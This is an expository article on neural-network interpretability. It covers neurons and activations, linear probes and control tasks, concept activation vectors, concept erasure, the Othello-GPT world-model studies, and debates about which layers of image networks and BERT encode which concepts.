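# Concepts in the hidden layers of neural networks: single neurons, groups of neurons, and what each explains

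## Neurons, hidden layers and the three claims

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple numerical steps. The numbers in between belong to the network's hidden layers. An automatic training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs are right, and the numbers in the hidden layers are a by-product that nobody chooses by hand. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, ask whether these numbers stand for things people have words for, such as wheels, snow or plural nouns, and whether to look for those things in one computing unit at a time or in several together.

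### Layers, neurons and activations

The computing unit of a neural network is the neuron, which only slightly resembles a brain cell. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) define it as a unit that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A very common choice is ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without some nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

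A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel, and a hidden layer is any layer between input and output. These layers are called "hidden" because the training data contain inputs and correct answers but no values for the layers in between. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* describes hidden units as features that nobody observes directly but that help with prediction.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example of a small layer that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the layer before it. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67. The second neuron's activation is 1.57. The third has only negative weights and a sum of about −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Together, these activations form the layer's activation vector, (0.67, 1.57, 0), which changes with the input.

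An activation vector is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide from 2026, gives an example with three neurons. If the network's activation vectors for cats in many contexts average (0.8, 0, 0.35), the arrow from the origin to that point is a direction. A new input's score along this direction is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching entry, so an input with activations (0.6, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.48 + 0 + 0.07 = 0.55. A direction is therefore a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case with weight 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron. Much work in the field assumes that concepts correspond to directions. More recent work, such as the study that *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026) reproduces, also looks for curved shapes.

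A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name and check, such as "contains a wheel", while a feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not anyone has a word for it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists concepts at several levels of abstraction, from words that start with "anti-" through direct objects to the names of capital cities. How closely a network's features match such concepts is an empirical question.

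### Image networks and transformers

Most of the image networks in this literature are convolutional. A neuron in such a network is a filter, a small pattern of weights that slides across the picture and does the same calculation at every position. Its output is a map, with one number for each position. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a "channel" and use "neuron" for one position within it. The more common usage, and the one that matters for concepts, treats the whole channel as one neuron, because a filter for fur responds to fur anywhere in the image. To get a single number per image, researchers usually take the map's maximum or average.

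Language models are mostly transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they process these tokens. Each token starts as a vector. Each layer then adds to it an attention output, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP, which processes one token position at a time. The running total is called the residual stream: r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where r is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the stream's final value.

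The neurons are inside the MLP. The MLP multiplies the vector it receives by one weight matrix, applies the nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the width of the residual stream. The neurons' activations are the numbers that come out of the nonlinear function. Feldhus and Kopf say that a layer usually has four times as many neurons as the width of the stream. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in total.

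The reason for stopping at this point in the calculation is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so replacing the neurons with mixtures of neurons would change what the MLP computes. In the residual stream, by contrast, an engineer could rotate all the axes, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and end up with essentially the same model. It therefore makes more sense to talk about directions there than about individual coordinates. Axes that the architecture singles out, as it does for neurons, are called a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues suspect that having a privileged basis is why MLP activations worked much better than MLP outputs when they traced computations.

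Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. This definition suits ReLU, but it causes confusion with many current models, which use smoother functions and then multiply the result by another number, so the product can be strongly negative. In such a neuron, positive and negative activations may play different roles.

### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network shows most of what is at issue. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The task is to output 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise, a function that logicians call XOR. Jurafsky and Martin solve it with two hidden neurons, following a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues:

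- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Exactly one on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

No weighted sum of the raw inputs can do this job, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Suppose w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b were positive for every "yes" and zero or negative for every "no". With both inputs off, b ≤ 0. With only one on, w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding those two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b > −b ≥ 0. But w1 + w2 + b is the score with both inputs on, which must be zero or negative, so there is a contradiction.

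The hidden layer solves this by moving the points. Inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both map to the activation vector (1, 0), while the two "no" cases map to (0, 0) and (2, 1). A weighted sum along the direction with weights 1 and −2 now gives the answer exactly.

Neither neuron gives the answer alone. The neuron h2 is 0 for three of the input combinations, one of them a "no" and two of them a "yes", so no rule can recover the answer from h2. The other neuron, h1, counts the inputs that are on, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. Treating 1 as "yes" and both 0 and 2 as "no" gets every case right, but that rule is itself a nonlinear step. A later neuron that takes h1 as its only input can split its range at only one threshold, and no single threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2. Whether a neuron "has" a concept therefore depends partly on how much computation is allowed in reading it.

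Both neurons are also easy to describe, since h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 detects when both are on. Each is a good unit for explaining its own property, but neither is a good unit for explaining "exactly one on", because the output can get that property only from the two neurons together.

### Ablation and steering

The evidence about the two-neuron network so far comes from observing it, but researchers can also intervene. Ablation means removing a component and seeing what changes, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over some set of inputs. In the two-neuron network, the averages over the four inputs are 1 for h1 and 0.25 for h2, and the outputs are as follows.

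| Inputs on | Intact | h1 set to 0 | h1 set to 1 | h2 set to 0 | h2 set to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 0 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Replacing h2 with zero or with its average does the same kind of damage. The network then gives its highest output when both inputs are on, so h2 must normally suppress the output in that case. For h1, the result depends on the replacement. With zero the network never answers 1, and with the average it answers 1 even when both inputs are off. An experimenter who tried only one replacement could confidently give an incomplete account of h1.

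Replacing an activation with zero is simpler than replacing it with its average, but as Arora and colleagues point out, it may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Using the average reduces this problem in large models but doesn't eliminate it. In this network, when both inputs are on, setting h1 to zero gives the activation vector (0, 1), and setting it to its average gives (1, 1). Neither vector occurs in the intact network.

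Ablation can give quite clean results in real networks. Feucht and Bau describe experiments by Bau and colleagues on a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Zeroing one neuron that responded to snow cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%, so the classifier relied partly on that neuron but clearly had other evidence too. In a second network, which generates pictures of churches, zeroing twenty neurons associated with trees removed more than half of the tree pixels from the output.

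Steering works in the other direction, by changing the activations to produce something. In the two-neuron network, adding 1 to h1 when both inputs are off gives the activation vector (1, 0), and the output becomes 1 as if one input were on. Similarly, Bau and colleagues switched on "door" neurons at a chosen place in an image, and the generator drew an extra door there if a door made sense in that place. Switching them on in the sky had no effect. The neurons evidently contributed to doors but did not alone determine whether one appeared, since later layers also used the surroundings.

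The best-known case in a language model is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a public demonstration that ran for 24 hours. Anthropic had found a specific combination of neurons in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active in response to mentions or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic increased the activity of that combination, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers to almost anything. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. This is good evidence that the combination influences what the model writes about, but it doesn't show whether any one neuron in the combination would have had the same effect.

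### Local and distributed codes

The choice between one unit and many is older than modern neural networks. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the British vision researcher Barlow proposed five "dogmas" about how single nerve cells relate to what people perceive. One is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. This is weaker than claiming one neuron per thing, but it is close to that claim, and it gives experimenters a reason to study cells individually.

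In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) used the name "local representation" for the extreme case, in which the network has one computing element for each entity. They granted that this is easy to understand and build, because the layout of the network mirrors the layout of the knowledge, but thought its naturalness had led many people to assume it was the best way to use parallel hardware. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over several units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for several entities. Paul Smolensky made a related argument in the same year, which Arora and colleagues cite for the point that the concepts a network computes with need not correspond to individual neurons.

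*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy code in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. With three neurons, this code covers three things, the same number as a local code. With 100 neurons, a local code covers 100 things, but there are 4,950 pairs. The pairs become ambiguous when several things are present, because a cat on a chair switches on all three neurons, and so does a cat next to some bread. A code like this therefore works well only when few things are present at once. The same condition applies to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

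A layer can use a local code for some concepts and a distributed code for others. The two-neuron network has a local code for "both on", which is h2, and a distributed code for "exactly one on".

### The three claims

Three propositions about hidden layers often travel together in this literature:

1. Hidden layers encode human concepts. Given a layer's activation vector, one can tell whether the input had some property that people have a word for. The usual instrument is a probe, a small model trained to do the telling.
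2. A single neuron is often a poor unit for explaining what a layer does. A short description of one neuron fails to predict when it is active, or what it contributes to the output.
3. Groups of neurons that act together are better units. A short description of the group predicts more than the same effort spent on its members one by one.

Each of the three claims could be true without the other two. A network with a purely local code, with one neuron for snow, another for doors and so on, encodes concepts, but its neurons are excellent units and grouping them adds nothing. A second network might get its answers right through properties that nobody could name and that are thoroughly mixed across the layer. Its single neurons are poor units, but no concept is present and groups may be just as opaque. In a third network, each neuron might have a modest and predictable effect on the output, and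 sets of neurons a larger and more predictable one, while nothing in the layer matches a word that people use. Only the claim that groups are better units would be true of that network.

The claim about single neurons is the most disputed. Feldhus and Kopf see a basic difficulty in the fact that a neuron often responds to diverse and apparently unrelated inputs, so no single description fits it. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in an essay that much of this apparent confusion comes from bad tools and that most neurons have one main meaning. In a reply quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning of its own, such as one for pointed objects, could do something quite different in combination with another. This worry would stand even if Cammarata were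 right about single neurons. In the two-neuron network, for example, each neuron can be understood separately, but neither shows what the two do together.

The claim about groups is worth testing only if it limits which groups count. If a group can be the whole layer, the claim is automatically true for any concept the layer encodes. A useful group has to be much smaller than the layer, or at least have a simple rule for its weights. Searching for such a group can also produce false matches. One layer of GPT-2 XL contains more than twenty million pairs of neurons, and a few of them will appear to match almost any concept by chance. A good match is therefore weak evidence until it holds up on inputs not used in the search.

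## What it means for a layer to encode a concept

Saying that a layer "encodes" a concept such as "contains a dog" can mean three things. The first is that the information is present, so the activation vector determines, in principle, whether the input contains a dog. The second is that the information is readable, so a simple calculation on the activations gives the answer. The third is that the network uses the information to compute its output. Each claim needs different evidence, and a probe's high score is mainly evidence that the information is readable.

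### Why presence is too weak

A hidden layer computes its activations from the input and nothing else. Anything one can work out from the activations, one could therefore also work out from the input, by running the layer first. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality:

I(C; h(x)) ≤ I(C; x)

Here C is the concept, x the input, h(x) the activation vector, and I the mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A photograph of a dog already contains the concept in this sense, and so does the same photograph with its pixels in a scrambled but fixed order. No layer can contain more information about the concept than the photograph does.

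In the two-neuron network for "exactly one on", the hidden layer holds less information than the input, because it no longer distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0). But a weighted sum of the hidden neurons can give the answer, which a weighted sum of the inputs could not.

To test whether a concept is readable from a layer, and not just present in it, we have to limit what the probe can compute. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an arbitrarily powerful probe just measures mutual information. Probes are usually limited to a weighted sum of the layer's activations, partly because each neuron in the next layer also starts by computing one.

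### Linear probes

For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The weight vector w has one entry per neuron, b is a constant, and p is the probability the probe assigns to the concept being present. With more than two labels, the probe has one weight vector per label and turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

To train a probe, a researcher collects inputs, labels each with y = 1 or y = 0, runs them through the network without changing it, and records the activations of one layer. Gradient descent then adjusts w and b in small, repeated steps to lower the average of −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p). The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on inputs not used in training. In the two-neuron network, w = (10, −20) and b = −5 give a score of 5 when exactly one input is on and −5 otherwise, so p is about 0.993 or 0.007.

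The vector w is a direction in the layer, so a successful linear probe also shows where to look for the concept. But a probe can only find concepts that somebody has defined well enough to label.

### Control tasks

The standard objection is that the probe may have learned the concept on its own instead of finding it in the layer. The probe trains on correct answers, and if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns on its own.

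Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" was assigned "preposition", it had that tag in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They then trained the same kind of probe on both tasks.

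| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference the probe's selectivity, which is not the same as a neuron's selectivity. The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a fair amount. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe still reached 96.3%, which makes raw accuracy look even less informative.

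Linear probes are not always the right choice. On the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, probes with a hidden layer did better than a simpler probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about syntax was present in a form the simpler probe could not extract.

Control tasks have also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they reward pure memorising and don't resemble language, because a word's random tag is the same in every sentence, whereas "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on them, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but its other tests suggested the opposite. A layer that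 represents word identity very clearly will make random tags easy for many probes. Low selectivity is therefore better treated as inconclusive than as proof that the concept is missing, as it is in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

Some work on current language models doesn't fit a classifier. It takes the average activation vector on inputs with the concept, subtracts the average on inputs without it, and applies the resulting direction to a separate dataset. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) notes that the probe's flexibility is then no longer the main worry, but the score still needs a baseline. It uses both shuffled labels and random directions as controls. The two controls differed more in their spread than in their average, so how surprising a raw score looks can depend on which control a researcher picks.

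### Concept activation vectors

A direction can also help test whether a concept matters to a particular prediction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this. An analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as striped things, and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The concept activation vector v is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, so it points from "random" towards "striped".

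Now let g(h) be the network's score for the class "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations h. The sensitivity of that score to stripes, for one picture, is the directional derivative

S = ∇g(h)·v

S is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move a tiny distance along v. The overall score, called TCAV for "testing with concept activation vectors", is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive, regardless of its size.

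The two-neuron network shows why a TCAV score needs to be compared with the scores of random concepts. Its output is h1 − 2·h2, so the gradient is (1, −2) for every input. The direction for "both on" is (0, 1), which gives S = −2 everywhere and a TCAV score of 0. But a random direction will also score exactly 0 or 1, unless it is perpendicular to the gradient. Only the average over many random directions is near 0.5.

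Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with a different set of random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. At one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a variant that compares the concept's scores directly with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), the all-or-nothing counting of signs can still make the score overconfident and highly variable, while averaging over several vectors takes more computation and tends to make it underconfident.

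Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in an experiment where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. Then they tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores matched this result. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the share of wrong captions rose, and so did the picture's TCAV score.

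This is decent evidence that the method can track a network's use of a concept. But a vector can still mix a concept with whatever appears alongside it in the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the people in the CEO pictures wore suits.

### Erasing or changing a concept

Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe only as a source of hypotheses, because probes detect correlations. Testing whether the network uses the concept requires an intervention. One such intervention, concept erasure, removes the information about a concept from the activations and then runs the rest of the network on the result.

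In the simplest version, with w scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Every input then scores zero along w. Other directions may still carry the concept, so one can train a new probe on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until new linear probes do no better than guessing. If removing these directions changes the output much more than removing random ones does, the network was relying on something in the erased part.

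In the two-neuron network, the direction for "exactly one on" is (1, −2) divided by its length, √5. Erasing it has this effect:

| Inputs on | h before | h after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| one | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 0 |
| both | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The output is now always 0, so the network did use this direction. But the concept is not completely gone, because the three edited points lie on one line, with "one" between "neither" and "both", and a nonlinear probe could still pick out the middle point. Erasure that prevents every linear probe from detecting a concept can therefore leave information that a later, nonlinear layer could recover.

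A stricter test is to change the concept's value and predict what the network will then output. Damage to the network could easily spoil its output, but is unlikely to produce the predicted one.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network was trained only to predict a legal next move. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

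Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any of the games that open with the square C5 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The list of moves determines the board, so the input was certain to contain the state of the board, but it was an open question whether that state could be read from the hidden layers. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly. Their lowest error rate was 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the random network.

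These successful probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the natural worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. The random network partly answers this worry, because it also passes on some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe could not build an accurate board from that information.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported a different state for one square, then let the network continue. They repeated the edit at each later layer, since those layers also receive information from before the edit. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The network's predictions followed the altered board, with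 an average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. They also followed another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, and that the network therefore could never have seen, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

#### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. Relabelling each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, raised the accuracy of linear probes on the same network from at most 75% to 99.6%.

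This happens because reading a disc's colour from the layer is the same kind of problem that the two-neuron network solves. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m·t = 1 and white when m·t = −1. If the layer has one direction for m and another for t, colour depends on whether the two agree, which a probe with a hidden layer can detect but a weighted sum of m and t cannot.

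The 75% also fits this account. About 53% of squares in the data are empty, and whether a square is empty depends only on whether anyone has played there. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would get about 76%.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the result against a stricter baseline, the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The linear black/white probe scored below that baseline. A linear mine/theirs probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so it must be detecting the effects of captures as well as the positions of the moves.

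Nanda and colleagues also edited the board much more simply, by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector for a square at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and removing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. Editing too few layers didn't work as well. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that several layers build the board and use it at the same time, so editing one layer may not be enough to control the board even if it can be read from that layer.

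*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the board layout when they learn Othello. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on several variants of the game and found that probe directions from one variant could steer a network on another almost as well as that variant's own directions, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the probe has found the one direction the network uses.

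The board also does not fully explain how the network picks its moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps, in which the network updates the board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the full board. Board edits still worked in these cases, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network probably has more than one way to find a legal move.

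After the first round of probing, a researcher who had tried only linear probes with the obvious labels, black and white, could easily have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent the board. A failed probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent, since the network may represent a closely related concept instead.

### A concept that the network never uses

Information that a probe can read from a layer doesn't always influence the model's output as it did in Othello-GPT. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) tried to make game-playing sequence models predict illegal moves. Misleading the board probe was a poor way to do this, and when an attack succeeded, the probe's board was often more accurate than the model's own prediction. Training a model together with a board probe barely improved the legality of its moves.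 The paper concludes that the board the probe reads has only a limited causal link to the moves the model predicts.

We get the extreme case if we add to the two-neuron network an input x3, which is irrelevant to the task, and a neuron h3 = ReLU(x3) with an output weight of zero. A probe can read x3 perfectly from h3, since the two are equal, but the network never uses h3, so setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged.

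Interventions can still go wrong here if x3 happens to depend on x1 and x2 in the probe's training data. Suppose x3 is on in those data exactly when only one of x1 and x2 is on, and the remaining examples are split equally between those with both off and those with both on. The average activation vector is then (1, 0, 1) with x3 on and (1, 0.5, 0) with x3 off, and the difference between them is the direction (0, −0.5, 1).

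The score along this direction correctly distinguishes x3 on from x3 off for all eight combinations of inputs, including those missing from the training data. It is at least 0.5 when x3 is on and at most 0 when x3 is off. Adding the direction to the activations raises the output by 1, and erasing it also changes the output. The whole effect comes from the −0.5 on h2, so it doesn't prove that the network uses x3, though a researcher could reasonably think it does.

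Switching x3 on and off in the input while keeping x1 and x2 fixed reveals the mistake, because the output never changes. The same test on a real language model requires pairs of texts that differ in one concept and in nothing else the model might use. Sharkey and colleagues note that methods built on such counterfactual data can identify what the network relies on, but need more specialised data than probes do.

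## At which depth concepts appear

A probe on one layer tests for a concept at one depth in the network. Running the same probe at every layer gives a curve of results by depth, and such curves are the main support for the common claim that knowledge forms in the hidden layers. That claim conflates concepts with facts. Concepts appear in the activations, which last only while the network processes one input. Facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, have to be in the weights, which stay the same for every input. Evidence about the depth at which concepts appear therefore doesn't necessarily show where facts are stored.

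### Edges, textures and objects

The familiar progression from edges to textures to parts of objects comes largely from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They trained an eight-layer image network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To see what had activated a neuron, they kept its activation, set all others in the layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, back to pixels. They did this for the nine strongest responses of each neuron they examined.

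Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards. Nine photographs that activated one neuron in layer 5 seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the neuron was responding to the grass in the background.

The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) criticizes the reliance on such pictures because the inventors of the method usually interpret them, by eye. But Zeiler and Fergus also evaluated the layers quantitatively. They froze the network, trained a linear classifier on the output of one layer at a time, and tested it on two other collections of photographs.

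| Layer | Accuracy, Caltech-101 | Accuracy, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) put a linear probe after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a deeper image network, and trained each probe to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The error was 99% on the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%. Some of the improvement could come from layer size, because each probe received one number per neuron and deeper blocks have more neurons. But blocks 8 to 13 all have 1,024 neurons, and the error still fell from 77% to 51% over those six blocks.

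Training pushes the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, and the earlier layers become more separable only as a by-product. But the probes were trained to detect the classes that the network had learned to output, so it isn't surprising that they did best near the output. A concept unrelated to the output could easily be most detectable at a different depth. Untrained layers are also a useful baseline, because they too can lower a probe's error. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

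#### Transfer between networks

Another way to study depth is to move layers from one network to another. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split the ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B, with 500 classes and about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of the network trained on A, froze them, added new layers with random weights on top, and trained those new layers on B. If the new network does as well as one trained on B from the start, the copied layers must be general enough for both sets of classes.

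Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly when layer 3 was also transferred, and fell further with layers 4 to 7. Deeper layers being more specialised explains only part of this loss. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first n layers of network B, froze them, and retrained the rest on B's own task. Specialisation could not reduce accuracy here, yet accuracy dropped when they cut the network after layers 3 to 6, and most at 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had apparently adapted to each other during training in a way that the new upper layers could not relearn alone. This adaptation accounted for most of the loss in transfer at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation for most of it at layers 6 and 7.

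When the copied layers were allowed to continue learning, the drop in accuracy disappeared, and networks that started from A's layers were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than those trained only on B. So even fairly specialised layers are a useful starting point for other classes.

### Grammar and meaning in BERT

The pattern across layers is less regular for text than for images. *Capsule Lens* (2026) measured how well concepts are separated at each layer. In several image encoders, separation increased sharply near the final layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, concepts became less separated in later layers, especially concepts about particular words.

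The best-known claim about depth in language models is that grammar comes before meaning. It goes back to Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. BERT is a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words, and its large version has 24 layers. For each of eight labelling tasks, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. The probe for layer ℓ could use a weighted mixture of all layers up to ℓ, so the difference between successive scores shows how much each layer adds:

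Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ−1)

They summarised each task by its expected layer, Σ ℓ·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums starting at layer 1. If the scores at layers 0 to 3 were 80, 88, 90 and 92, the differences Δ(ℓ) would be 8, 2 and 2, and the expected layer would be (8 + 4 + 6)/12 = 1.5.

Parts of speech appeared earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while results on the more semantic tasks improved gradually across almost the whole network. Individual sentences could depart from this order. Given "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a city, and labelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after the semantic roles had become clear.

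#### Objections to the ordering

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced these results but attributed much of the ordering to the distance between the relevant words. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 over short distances and 6 over long ones, and names of people and places have expected layers of 4 and 7. Dependencies then come first at either distance. But if the test data contain mostly long dependencies and short names, the average will be near 6 for dependencies and near 4 for names, so names will seem to come first. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in BERT for these two tasks. By varying the mix of distances, they could get 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

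Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, went further and called the pipeline claim "at best, inconclusive". They pointed out that in Tenney and colleagues' data, the largest gain for every task came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came in the first. In a separate set of ten tasks, only surface properties such as sentence length were clearly lower in the network than the rest. The rank correlation between the tasks' best layers and the supposed order was 0.596, and it fell to 0.269 without the surface tasks. A task's best layer can also be nearly meaningless. For verb tense, the accuracies at a middle layer and a top layer differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

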